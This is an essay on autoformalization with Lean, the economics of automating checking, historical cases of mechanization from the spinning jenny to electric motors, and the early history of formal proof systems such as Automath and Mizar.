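# Autoformalization and the cost of automating knowledge work

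## What a machine-checked proof is, and when automating a task pays

Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate mathematics and other technical reasoning from ordinary language into code that a computer can check step by step. Formalization is the broader term for translating definitions, statements and proofs in this way, whether a person or an AI does it. By the early 1910s, logicians had shown that ordinary mathematics can be written in formal languages precise enough for this kind of checking. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, dates the first software for doing it in practice to around 1970, and for the next half century people wrote the code largely by hand. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of the writing. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that a colleague suggested in February 2026 that they try this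 on their joint papers, and that two of the papers were in checkable form within a month.

A technique can work and still cost too much to use. A mathematician or an accounting firm has a reason to hand a task to a machine only if the total cost, including supervision and mistakes, is lower than the cost of having a person do it. Formal proof changes one part of that total, the cost of checking.

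### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar are well-known examples. Most of the 2026 work uses Lean, which is also a programming language. Taylor chose it mainly for Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that Lean's community builds and reviews. Mathlib has more than two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school.

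Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a paper from Meta, illustrate the idea with a very small theorem: if a natural number x is less than 2, then x + 3 is less than 5. On paper the proof is one sentence (add 3 to both sides). In Lean, with the layout and the names changed a little for readability, it looks like this:

```
theorem below_five (x : Nat)
    (small : x < 2) :
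    x + 3 < 5 := by
  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right small 3
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces x as a natural number, one of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean's library already contains the definitions of `Nat` and of the signs for addition and "less than". The second line is the hypothesis that x is less than 2, labelled `small` so that the proof can refer to it. The third line is the conclusion. The sign `:=` separates the statement from the proof that follows it.

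The proof here is a single instruction. The fourth line applies an earlier theorem from the library, `Nat.add_lt_add_right`, to the hypothesis `small` and the number 3. By that theorem, adding the same number on the right of both sides of an inequality preserves the inequality.

Lean turns the instruction into a proof term, a complete record of every step in the argument, and passes it to the kernel, the small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. Here the kernel works out that the earlier theorem, applied to `small` and 3, yields x + 3 < 2 + 3, and it computes that 2 + 3 is 5. The result matches the third line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the third line had been x + 3 < 4, which is false when x is 1, the match would have failed and Lean would have shown an error.

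The earlier theorem rests on others, and those rest on the definitions, so formal mathematics is cumulative. Rammal and colleagues give the example of compact metric spaces, a standard object in analysis. Nobody can state a theorem about them in Lean until metrics, topological spaces and compactness have formal definitions. The definitions and theorems that must be formalized before a result are its prerequisites. In May 2026, Mathlib still had large gaps in these prerequisites, for instance in differential geometry.

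Trust in a proof checked by Lean depends on the kernel, so the kernel is kept small. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put it at a couple of thousand lines. Bugs in the rest of the system, or in whatever wrote the proof, do no harm, because the kernel should still reject a faulty proof. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion. The online guide *What is the kernel?* explains that however complicated the search for a proof is, it has to end in a proof term in a small, simple language. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, say this is why Lean suits AI. Language models make things up, sometimes very persuasively, but a proof's persuasiveness has no effect on whether the kernel accepts it. The kernel is still a program, though, and can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin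 Buzzard's blog about Lean, mentions a bug the kernel had in 2026, of the kind that can let a false proof through.

Lean also has legitimate ways to leave a proof out. One is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. If it replaces the fourth line above, Lean issues a warning and then treats the theorem as proved. Another is an axiom, an assertion that Lean takes as given. Later theorems that rely on a `sorry` or an axiom have the same gap, but Lean's editor still shows tick marks beside them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends printing the list of axioms behind a theorem. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any `sorry` the theorem depends on appears as an additional entry. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that received the tick marks but was exposed by an extra entry in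 that list.

### Translating the statement and finding the proof

An AI system that formalizes a paper translates each claim into a formal statement and produces a proof of that statement. The kernel checks only the proof. Lean rejects a statement that breaks the rules of the language, but it compiles any well-formed statement, even one that is false or doesn't match the paper's claim.

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the original text meant. Faithfulness matters most for the headline statement, the formal sentence that a body of proof code is meant to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example of an unfaithful statement. The intended claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the formal version adds the hypothesis that the prime equals 4. No such prime exists, so the theorem applies to no numbers, yet the kernel accepts it.

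People who publish formal proofs are generally open about this limit. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of research papers that AI has formalized, has a notice saying that the kernel has checked the code but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful.

It is also possible to formalize a statement without proving it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that added both the statement and the proof of a theorem of Dirichlet's about prime numbers to Mathlib. The project also supplied a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, but no proof.

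A formal proof reduces how much a referee has to read. Instead of reading the whole argument, as with a prose proof, the referee can leave it to the kernel and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues for this division of labour, and Lean's own tools support it. A person writes a file with the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof, and an AI system returns the same statement with a proof. A program named comparator then confirms that the two statements match down to the definitions, that the proof uses no unapproved axioms, and that the kernels accept it. In its strictest mode, comparator uses several kernels written by different programmers. Learning to read statements doesn't take years, either. Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in the class, found that about ten hours of teaching were enough for him to check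 later that Lean versions of his own papers were correct.

It helped that he knew what his papers meant and worked in an area where most of the definitions were already available. Reading the formal statement is sometimes a big job too. Xena cites a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

### The cost threshold

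The cost threshold is the point at which a machine's full cost for a task falls below a person's. As a formula, automating the task pays when

c/p + v + eL < w

Here w is the full cost of having a person do the work, including pay, overheads, review and errors. For the machine, c is the cost of one attempt and p is the probability that an attempt passes the task's test. The ratio c/p comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025). If attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts N up to and including the first success satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, because the first attempt always happens and, with probability 1 − p, it fails and the process starts again. So N = 1/p, and the expected cost of a success is c/p. If a model never succeeds, p = 0 and this cost is infinite, however cheap each attempt is.

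The other two terms, v and eL, apply after a result passes. Human review costs v. An accepted result has probability e of being wrong, and L is the loss if it is, so eL is the average loss per accepted result.

An invented example shows how the terms compare. Suppose a person would charge $400 to establish some technical result. An AI system makes attempts at $5 each and one in five passes, so c/p is $25. One accepted result in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong result causes a loss of $1,000, so eL is $10. The remaining term is the cost of reading. Suppose reading a whole proof costs $400 of somebody's time, and reading the statement alone costs $60.

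| What a person reads (invented figures) | Attempts | Reading | Errors | Total, against $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, in full | $25 | $2,000 | $10 | $2,035 |
| The passing attempt, in full | $25 | $400 | $10 | $435 |
| The statement only | $25 | $60 | $10 | $95 |

At $435 the machine costs more than the person, and at $95 it costs much less. Both rows use the same AI system, with the same price and success rate, so automatic checking alone changes the decision whether to automate.

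The top row is the usual situation outside mathematics, where no program can sort good attempts from bad and a person has to read each one. Each attempt then includes the cost of review, which makes the fraction (c + v)/p. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, made this calculation for real office work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations and priced each by the time it took an expert, at the median wage for the job. The average in the graded subset was $398, so the $400 in the example is typical. Counting only the price of running it, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the experts, and its work was judged better than a professional's 39% of the time. When the calculation included an expert reading every attempt, trying again after a bad one and doing the job by hand if the attempts kept failing, GPT-5 was 1.63 times cheaper.

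GPT-5 dates from 2025, and better models pass more often. But even with a model that never failed, review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, as Lijo (2026) calculates from the same data in *Counting the Bandages*. The GDPval figures also omit eL, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Expert graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use.

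Reading less lowers v but raises e. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short AI-written briefs, nine figures in each, against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The test used an AI reviewer, and people may behave differently.

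Skimming can still be rational when little is at stake. In the invented example, someone who cut the cost of reading a prose proof to $60 by skimming would save money overall unless more than 31.5% of the accepted results were wrong. If the loss from a wrong result were $100,000 instead of $1,000, the tolerable error rate would drop to about 0.3%, which skimming is unlikely to achieve. Using the kernel saves the same amount without skipping any steps of the proof. The $60 is then spent on reading the statement, where most of the remaining errors are.

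Lijo suggests reporting the loss per error at which a tool stops saving money, because users know better than a researcher how much an error would cost them. That figure is $31,500 for the statement-only row. The row above has no such figure, because the machine would cost $425 even if errors cost nothing.

The formula leaves out the cost of building the system. *EULER* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for new mathematics, values expert time at $200 an hour, adds the cost of computing, and divides the total by the rate of verified results. It reports the 552 hours of development work separately. At $200 an hour, those hours come to $110,400, which is $1,104 a task over a hundred tasks and about $11 over ten thousand, so this kind of automation favours work that comes in bulk.

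The price of computing affects only c, and how much it matters depends on the other terms. With a full reading at $400, free computing would lower the machine's total from $435 to $410, which is still too much. With a $60 reading, the cost of an attempt could rise from $5 to $66 before the machine lost its advantage. Attempts at hard problems can cost that much. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports that on one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, six parallel attempts found a proof 94.2% of the time at a cost of $535. That is more than the person in the example would charge for the whole job, but it is very little for a research problem, since at EULER's rate it buys less than three hours of an expert's time.

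## 1760 to 1950: machines, wages and the division of calculating work

People compared the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker long before computers existed, and economic historians have reconstructed some of those decisions in enough detail to repeat the calculations. The cases below concern yarn, muskets, logarithms and factory power. Each suggests something different about when machines will take over checking proofs.

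### The spinning jenny

A woman spinning cotton on a wheel drew out a loose strand of fibre with one hand while the wheel turned a single spindle, which twisted the strand into yarn. The spinning jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves built in the mid-1760s, ran a row of spindles off one wheel and used a sliding bar with clamps to draw out the fibre. Jennies for use at home soon had 24 spindles. Britain reportedly had about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state aid, even though a French inspector of manufactures had obtained a jenny in 1771 and the government had promoted the machine since.

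Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, explains the gap by prices. Allen treats the jenny as an investment by a woman who spins at home for piece rates, and finds the return r from

J = Σ (wΔL − m)/(1 + r)^t, for t = 1, 2, … n

J is the price of the jenny, w a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL the days of labour the jenny saves per year, m the yearly cost of maintenance and n the machine's life in years. The return is the interest rate at which the present value of the future savings equals the purchase price. ΔL = YD(1 − 1/P), where Y is the days the spinner works per year, D the fraction of a full day she spends spinning, and P the ratio of her hourly output on the jenny to her hourly output on the wheel.

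In the central case, the spinner works 250 days a year for 40% of a full day, the equivalent of 100 full days. The jenny triples her output, so she can make the same yarn in a third of the time and save about 67 days a year. The machine lasts ten years, and annual maintenance costs a tenth of its price, a figure Allen took from a similar hand machine in 1950s India. The rest of the calculation uses English and French prices.

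| Central case | England, in pence | France, in sous |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6¼ | 9 |
| Value of labour saved in a year | 417 | 600 |
| Maintenance in a year | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving in a year | 333 | 320 |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

An English spinner recovered the price of a jenny in two and a half years, while a French spinner needed almost nine of the machine's ten years of life. Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so the jenny was a very good investment in England and a poor one in France. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, but this figure is rough because it relies on an inferred jenny price. When Allen varies the hours worked and the gain in output, the English return ranges from 12% to 59%, and the French return reaches 15% in only one of the nine combinations. Hargreaves and his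 backer may have spent up to £500 developing the jenny, and Allen concludes that there was no point in spending that money where nobody would use the machine.

Other historians have disputed both Allen's model and the wages he used. In Allen's formula, the spinner uses the jenny to work less. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that she would more plausibly keep her hours and spin more. If she triples her output and sells it all at the old rate, she gains 200 days' pay a year instead of 67, and the return on a jenny in France rises to more than 50% at Allen's own prices. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, accepts that the new assumption is more realistic, but says that a revised model, which counts the additional work of preparing the fibre and winding the yarn, still shows a profit in England and none in France.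 Spinners would also have to sell the extra yarn, and Gragnolati and colleagues argue that for some time only English sales grew enough to cover the cost of the machines.

The argument about wages has gone on longer. In a 2015 restatement of his case, Allen estimated that full-time spinners' earnings rose from 6 pence a day in 1700 to 8 in 1750 and 12 in the early 1770s, which would help explain why spinning machines appeared when they did. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, used the account books of merchants, parishes and workhouses and found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day, with no peak before the jenny. They also found that only the best spinners could spin four pounds of fibre a week, whereas Allen and others had assumed about a pound a day. The higher earnings figures came largely from travellers and pamphleteers, who tended to report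 what a "brisk" girl could earn.

Allen replied that the two sets of figures agree. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, and 40% of 8 pence is 3.2 pence. He added that many of the records came from spinning schools and poor-relief schemes, which were full of slow spinners. Humphries and Schneider had also suggested that employers mechanized to use the cheap labour of women and children. Allen pointed out that the jenny saved women's labour, so women's low pay reduced the incentive to buy one.

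Humphries and Schneider (2020) replied in *Losing the Thread* with 1,726 more observations. They noted that merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so a merchant's costs didn't depend on how many hours a spinner took. The rates per pound show no significant upward trend and no boom around 1760. They also noted that the 12-pence figure had dropped out of Allen's series. Without that figure, the series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

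Humphries and Schneider have the better case on the timing of the invention, but their evidence settles less than it appears to about whether a jenny was profitable, because Allen's formula uses only the product of wages and hours. His inputs amount to 2½ pence per working day, which is less than the account books show. At 3½ pence a day, the return is 59% for a woman who spun 250 days a year and 12% for one who spun 100. Humphries and Schneider think many women spun full time when there was fibre and did other work when there wasn't, but nobody knows how many days that came to. The French wage comes from Arthur Young, a travelling writer of the kind they distrust, and they call for a study of what continental spinners were paid.

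The formula also leaves out the people who lost the work. Spinning had employed over a million women and children in Britain by 1750. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (Schneider, 2026) uses a survey from the early 1830s to which 1,563 parishes replied. Of these, 14% had no work for women, and 34% had only scarce or irregular work for them. Several mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

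If the jenny is a guide, adoption follows relative prices. A method can be widely known but used only in the few places where labour is expensive compared with the machine. For proofs, what matters is the price the decision-maker faces. Journals seldom pay their referees, so a journal would save little by replacing them. A chip company that pays engineers to verify its designs could save a lot, and it should be among the first to have machines check proofs.

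### Interchangeable parts

Around 1800 a gunsmith made the firing mechanism of a musket by filing each piece until it fitted the pieces next to it. Parts from two muskets of the same model were not interchangeable, so repairing a broken musket took a skilled man. The American army wanted weapons that it could repair in the field with spare parts, an idea its officers had taken from France. Eli Whitney won a contract in 1798 and became famous for the idea, but parts from his surviving muskets don't interchange. Making parts interchangeable took about forty years of work, mostly at the federal armouries in Springfield, Massachusetts, and Harpers Ferry, Virginia, and at the shops of a few contractors. Merritt Roe Smith tells much of this history in *Harpers Ferry Armory and the New Technology* (1977), and David Hounshell follows the methods into private industry in *From the American System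 to Mass Production* (1984).

John Hall, the most successful of the early makers, began producing a breech-loading rifle at Harpers Ferry in 1819. He used about sixty gauges for a single rifle, each a piece of hardened steel cut to the correct dimensions. A part passed if it fitted its gauge, and the inspector did not need to know how the workman had made it. Hall also had every cut on a part measured from one fixed point, so that errors did not add up. If each cut can be off by a thousandth of an inch and a workman measures each of ten cuts from the one before it, the last may be off by a hundredth of an inch. If he measures them all from the same point, no cut is off by more than a thousandth.

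Interchangeable parts were expensive to make. The armoury had to make the gauges, keep a master set to test the working ones for wear, build special machines and throw away parts that a worker could have filed to fit. In the winter of 1826–27, government inspectors took apart a batch of Hall's rifles, mixed up the pieces and found that they went back together. By 1834 Simeon North, a contractor in Connecticut, was making rifles whose parts fitted Hall's. The Springfield armoury did not make the army's standard musket with interchangeable parts until the 1840s. Hounshell concludes that even then the interchangeable weapons almost certainly cost more apiece than weapons made by older methods. The War Department paid because it valued easy repairs, and as a public buyer it could go on paying for decades.

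Private manufacturers sold to customers who cared about price, and many were in no hurry to adopt interchangeable parts. Hounshell found that Singer was making about half a million sewing machines a year around 1880 and still employed men to file parts to fit. The large saving came when a factory no longer needed fitters, as at Ford when it introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. By then the army had been paying for gauges for about a century, and machinists trained in the armouries and their contractors' shops had taken the methods into other trades.

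In Smith's account, the Springfield and Harpers Ferry armouries had the same owner and made the same standard musket, yet Springfield took up the new methods much faster. Relative prices can't explain that difference. The armourers at Harpers Ferry thought of themselves as craftsmen who came and went as they liked, and local politicians protected them. When an army officer imposed fixed hours in 1842, they stopped work and sent a delegation by boat to complain to President Tyler.

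On this evidence, standardization is paid for in advance. In formal mathematics, a shared library such as Mathlib plays the role of a set of gauges. If the pattern holds, the first machine-checked proofs will cost more than ordinary refereeing, and a sponsor who wants something other than cheap refereeing will pay for them. Most of the benefit will go to later users who contributed nothing to the library.

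### De Prony's tables and the human computers

Until well into the twentieth century, people who calculated for a living depended on printed tables. A table of logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so navigators, surveyors and astronomers used one every day, and a misprint could cause errors for years. In the early 1790s the French revolutionary government was introducing decimal measures and wanted new tables for a right angle divided into 100 degrees. It gave the work to Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the land survey office. The plan included the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000, most of them to 14 decimal places, which was more than a small group of mathematicians could have finished in a reasonable time.

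De Prony said he found the answer in Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small operation. He planned to manufacture logarithms the same way, with three grades of worker. Five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators used the formulas to compute starting numbers and laid out the sheets. Another 60 to 80 workers filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction.

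The method of differences made this possible. An example is the formula x² + x + 41, which Charles Babbage later used to demonstrate his calculating machine. The first difference is how much each value exceeds the one before it, and the second difference is how much the first differences grow.

| x | Value | First difference, to the next value | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
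| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | | |

The second difference is always 2, so a worker who receives only the top row can produce the rest without knowing the formula. He adds the first difference to the current value to get the next value (41 + 2 = 43), then adds the second difference to the first difference to get the next first difference (2 + 2 = 4). The value after that is 43 + 4 = 47, and so on. For a formula whose highest power is x³, the third difference is constant and the worker needs one more column.

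Logarithms follow such a formula very closely over a short stretch, but not exactly. From 10,000 to 10,001 the logarithm rises by 0.0000434273, and over the next step by 0.0000434229. The rises shrink by about 0.000000004 each time, so steadily that a few columns of differences give many correct decimals. The small errors eventually build up, and a trained calculator has to supply fresh starting numbers.

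The method also makes checking quick. If a worker writes 48 instead of 47 in the table above and carries on correctly, every later value is 1 too high and the last is 72. A trained calculator who works out only the last value from the formula gets 71 and knows there is a mistake in the column. This test would miss two errors that cancel, so de Prony also had separate groups compute the tables twice and compared the results. Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the lowest grade knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. The finished tables filled 17 large manuscript volumes, which the government never printed in full.

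Smith had explained the benefits of dividing labour mainly by practice and saved time. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage added that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the amount of each skill it requires. A worker who makes the whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step and is paid at that skill's rate even during the easiest. Babbage calculated that pins made this way would cost three and three-quarter times as much as pins made by divided labour. He argued that mental work could be divided on the same principle, and that de Prony had proved it.

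Dividing the work creates a task simple enough for a machine, but it also makes that task cheap, so the machine saves less money. In an invented example, a table takes 100 hours, of which 5 need a mathematician at 20 shillings an hour, 10 need a trained calculator at 5 shillings, and 85 need somebody who can add, at 1 shilling. The table costs 2,000 shillings if the mathematician does everything, and 235 if the work is divided among the three. Once the work is divided, a machine that adds for nothing would save at most 85 shillings.

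Babbage spent years working on such a machine. His difference engine was meant to hold each column of the table on a stack of numbered wheels and do the additions when someone turned a handle. In an open letter of 1822, he estimated that it would let 12 people do work that had taken 96. The British government spent about £17,000 on the engine before giving up in 1842. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, was among those who advised against it, because he thought it useless. Airy employed teenage boys at low wages to do his own calculations at Greenwich.

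Lorraine Daston's *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994) describes how attitudes to calculation changed along with wages. In the eighteenth century, people saw skill in calculation as a sign of intelligence. Once low-paid workers did it in bulk, as in de Prony's office, it came to seem mechanical, and people could more easily imagine a machine doing it.

For the next hundred years, however, offices of people still did most large calculations. David Alan Grier tells their history in *When Computers Were Human* (2005), titled for the time when "computer" was a job. One of the largest offices was the Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 as work relief for the unemployed and grew to about 450 people. The mathematician Gertrude Blanch designed worksheets that broke the calculation of hard functions into single operations. Some workers only added and others only multiplied,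 writing positive numbers in black ink and negative numbers in red. The machines that such offices eventually adopted were often ordinary business equipment. At Britain's Nautical Almanac Office in the 1930s, about a century after Babbage, L. J. Comrie used bookkeeping machines as difference engines because demand from banks and shops had already made them cheap.

People split work into separate jobs before they mechanize it. If that holds for proofs, checking will first be divided into jobs such as stating the theorem, planning the argument and filling in the small steps. Machines will start with the small steps, and new jobs will appear in between. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, similarly expects automation to rearrange mathematical work more than it removes it. Ochigame also expects that somebody will have to explain computer-generated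 proofs to people, and may get little credit for it.

### The electric motor

In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why such a useful machine had spread so slowly. Economists at the time were puzzled that firms had bought so many computers with so little effect on measured productivity, and David thought the earlier delay might help explain the later one.

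A steam-powered factory had one big engine. It turned an iron shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines and up to the floors above. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the shaft, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were in use, and when a shaft needed repair, everything connected to it stopped.

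The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor, or gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This saved some fuel but kept the belts and the layout. The bigger change was to put a small motor on every machine. Without shafts to hold up, the building could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, run a crane overhead where the belts had been, and stop one machine without stopping its neighbours. All of this required redesigning the factory, which architects and engineers took years to learn how to do.

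Factory owners also had a good reason to wait, because fuel and upkeep for a working steam plant often cost less than the full price of a new building and new equipment. Electrification went fastest in growing industries that were building new factories anyway. Electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920. Over the next decade, manufacturing productivity grew much faster than before, and David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

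The evidence doesn't clearly separate the causes of the delay. Electricity became much cheaper relative to other goods in the same years, so part of the delay may have come from owners waiting for the price to fall, as with the jenny. David himself warned against using the history of motors to predict a timetable for computers. The physical explanation is more secure than the statistics, because a factory could not get the better layout while its motor still turned the old shafts.

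New machines generally bring gains only after people reorganize their work around them. A journal that adds a machine check but still asks two referees to read the whole paper takes on a new expense without reducing the reading. It would save time only if referees let the kernel check the steps, which depends on authors supplying formal proofs and editors being willing to rely on them.

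## 1967 to 2022: proof checking by hand, at about a week a page

For half a century after the first proof checkers appeared, hardly any mathematicians used them, because writing a formal proof by hand took too long.

### Automath and Mizar

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started work on Automath in 1967. The Dutch national organisation for pure research paid for the project, according to the *aut 4.1 manual*. A typical line of Automath introduces a name, gives the expression it stands for and states the expression's type, meaning what kind of thing it is, such as a natural number. De Bruijn treated propositions as types too. An expression whose type is the proposition "2 is greater than 1" counts as a proof of that proposition, so a program that can work out types can also check proofs. Lean's kernel works on the same principle.

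The largest test was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a short book that constructs the real and complex numbers from the rules of counting. Automath filled in no steps by itself, so L. S. van Benthem Jutting had to write out every one. *Length of formalizations* (Rudnicki, 2000) dates the work to 1968–1975. *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the AUTOMATH System* (van Benthem Jutting, 1977) reports that the translation ran to 13,433 lines on about 500 pages and that the computer verified it in 42 minutes. Even in the 1970s, the computer's time was a trivial part of the work. Van Benthem Jutting also disclosed two flaws in the checking program, which left him just short of complete certainty. According to *A study of Landau's Grundlagen der Analysis and AUTOMATH*, the program later disappeared along with the computer it ran on, but the text survived.

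Andrzej Trybulec began the Mizar project in Poland in 1973. He wanted a language that read like an ordinary paper, whereas de Bruijn had looked for the smallest language that could express mathematics. In early versions, each Mizar article opened with its own list of statements that the checker took as given. These could contradict each other, so nobody could safely build on the result. In *The Role of the Mizar Mathematical Library for Interactive Proof Development*, Bancerek, Byliński and colleagues (2017) describe a 1980s topology course in which students could at first use only facts already proved in Mizar. The teachers soon had to relax the rule because simple facts about sets were obvious to the students but tedious to prove.

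A Polish state research programme supported the project from 1987 to 1991, and about 100 researchers and students wrote almost 250 articles. In 1989 the developers began to combine the articles into a single library with one set of axioms. By 2017 the library contained 59,076 theorems. Few people in the West knew about the project before the 1990s. Paulson (2026), in *Mizar*, blames the Cold War, when Polish researchers could rarely travel to Western conferences and hardly any Western researchers went east.

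### The price of a page

An anonymous pamphlet, *The QED Manifesto* (1994), proposed a computer system that would hold all important mathematical knowledge, with strictly formal proofs. *The QED Workshop, May 18--20, 1994* records a meeting about the plan, held at Argonne National Laboratory and funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Mizar impressed the organisers, who put it at the centre of the project, but nobody built the QED system.

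The main obstacle was labour. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (2005) that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one 40-hour week. Writing a good informal version of the page takes about half a day, so the formal version takes ten times as long. Another writer, in a 2014 mailing-list exchange titled *Formal verification*, also put the figure at roughly 40 hours, compared with one hour to typeset the page.

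Much of that time went on steps that a textbook leaves out. Take the identity

(x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) = x³ + 6x²y + 11xy² + 6y³

A student can prove a simple algebraic identity by multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms. In an early proof assistant, users had to cite an axiom for each change in the order or grouping of the terms, and one such proof took about 30 lines. Later systems had tactics, small programs that assemble these steps, and Lean's `ring` tactic now proves the same identity in one line. Tactics helped less with whole theorems that textbooks take for granted. A complex analysis textbook may spend a few lines on the Jordan curve theorem, by which a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Mizar's users started formalizing the theorem in 1992 and still hadn't finished after about four person-years.

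Formal texts are also longer than their sources. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it translates. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compresses both files before comparing their sizes, so that long variable names and blank space make little difference. His web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists measurements for several systems, including HOL, another family of proof assistants.

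| Source text | Proof assistant | De Bruijn factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landau's book | Automath | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on topology and image processing | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Three pages on infinite series | HOL | 3.7 |
| One page on orderings | HOL | 1.3 |
| A passage of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| One page of number theory | HOL | 0.44 |

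Most of the values are close to 4, but Wiedijk suspects that people choose texts that suit their system, so a random page of mathematics might give a different figure. De Bruijn cared less about the size of the factor than about whether it stayed the same as the mathematics became more advanced. If it kept growing, formalizing research would be hopeless. Van Benthem Jutting roughly checked this by counting Automath expressions per word of Landau's German. The ratio rose from 3.8 in the first chapter to 6.4 in the fourth, which is full of definitions by cases, and fell to 5.5 in the fifth. The ratio was reasonably steady, but the check covered only one elementary book.

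Wiedijk also guessed that people would start using proof checkers for serious work once the factor fell below some threshold. But length is an imperfect measure of effort. By Barendregt and Wiedijk's figures, a formal text is four times as long as the original and takes ten times as long to write.

Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, used the factor to price a library covering an undergraduate degree. He assumed 12 subjects, a 400-page textbook for each, 3 kilobytes of text per page, a de Bruijn factor of 4, and 2.5 person-years of work per megabyte (1,024 kilobytes) of formal text:

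12 × 400 × 3 × 4 × 2.5/1,024 ≈ 140 person-years

This is about 12 person-years per textbook, or somewhat more than a week a page. The total is rough because the figure for work per megabyte comes from only two projects. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the library would have cost $14 million, which is modest for scientific infrastructure.

In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk says that the QED project failed mainly because very few people worked on formalization, partly because it had no "killer application". Formalizing a proof took a great deal of work and produced files with no immediate use, and the informal proof was usually convincing already. The files also looked like program code, which most mathematicians don't enjoy reading. And no project had found a way to let many people contribute to a library while keeping it well organized.

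Mathematicians had even less reason to formalize their own papers. At a week a page, a 20-page paper would take 800 hours, and it could take longer because research papers are usually denser than textbooks. The author could write other papers in that time, and journals did not ask for formal proofs. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, a 2024 collection of short essays by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, Yuri Matiyasevich could name only one journal that had papers checked by computer, *Formalized Mathematics*, founded in 1990.

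### Four famous theorems

A few groups checked proofs by hand despite the time it took. *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard, 2022) tells the history of the best-known projects, whose teams had quite different motives.

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and completed the proof with a specially written program that ran for over a month. Few people ever read the program. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research began formalizing a simpler 1997 version of the proof in Coq with Benjamin Werner, and finished in 2004 after about five years' work. The 60,000 lines of the formal proof cover both the computer calculation and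 the reasoning around it, so a reader has to trust only Coq, which has many other users. The work confirmed the theorem and also simplified the proof, because Gonthier invented a way of describing maps that made the Jordan curve theorem unnecessary.

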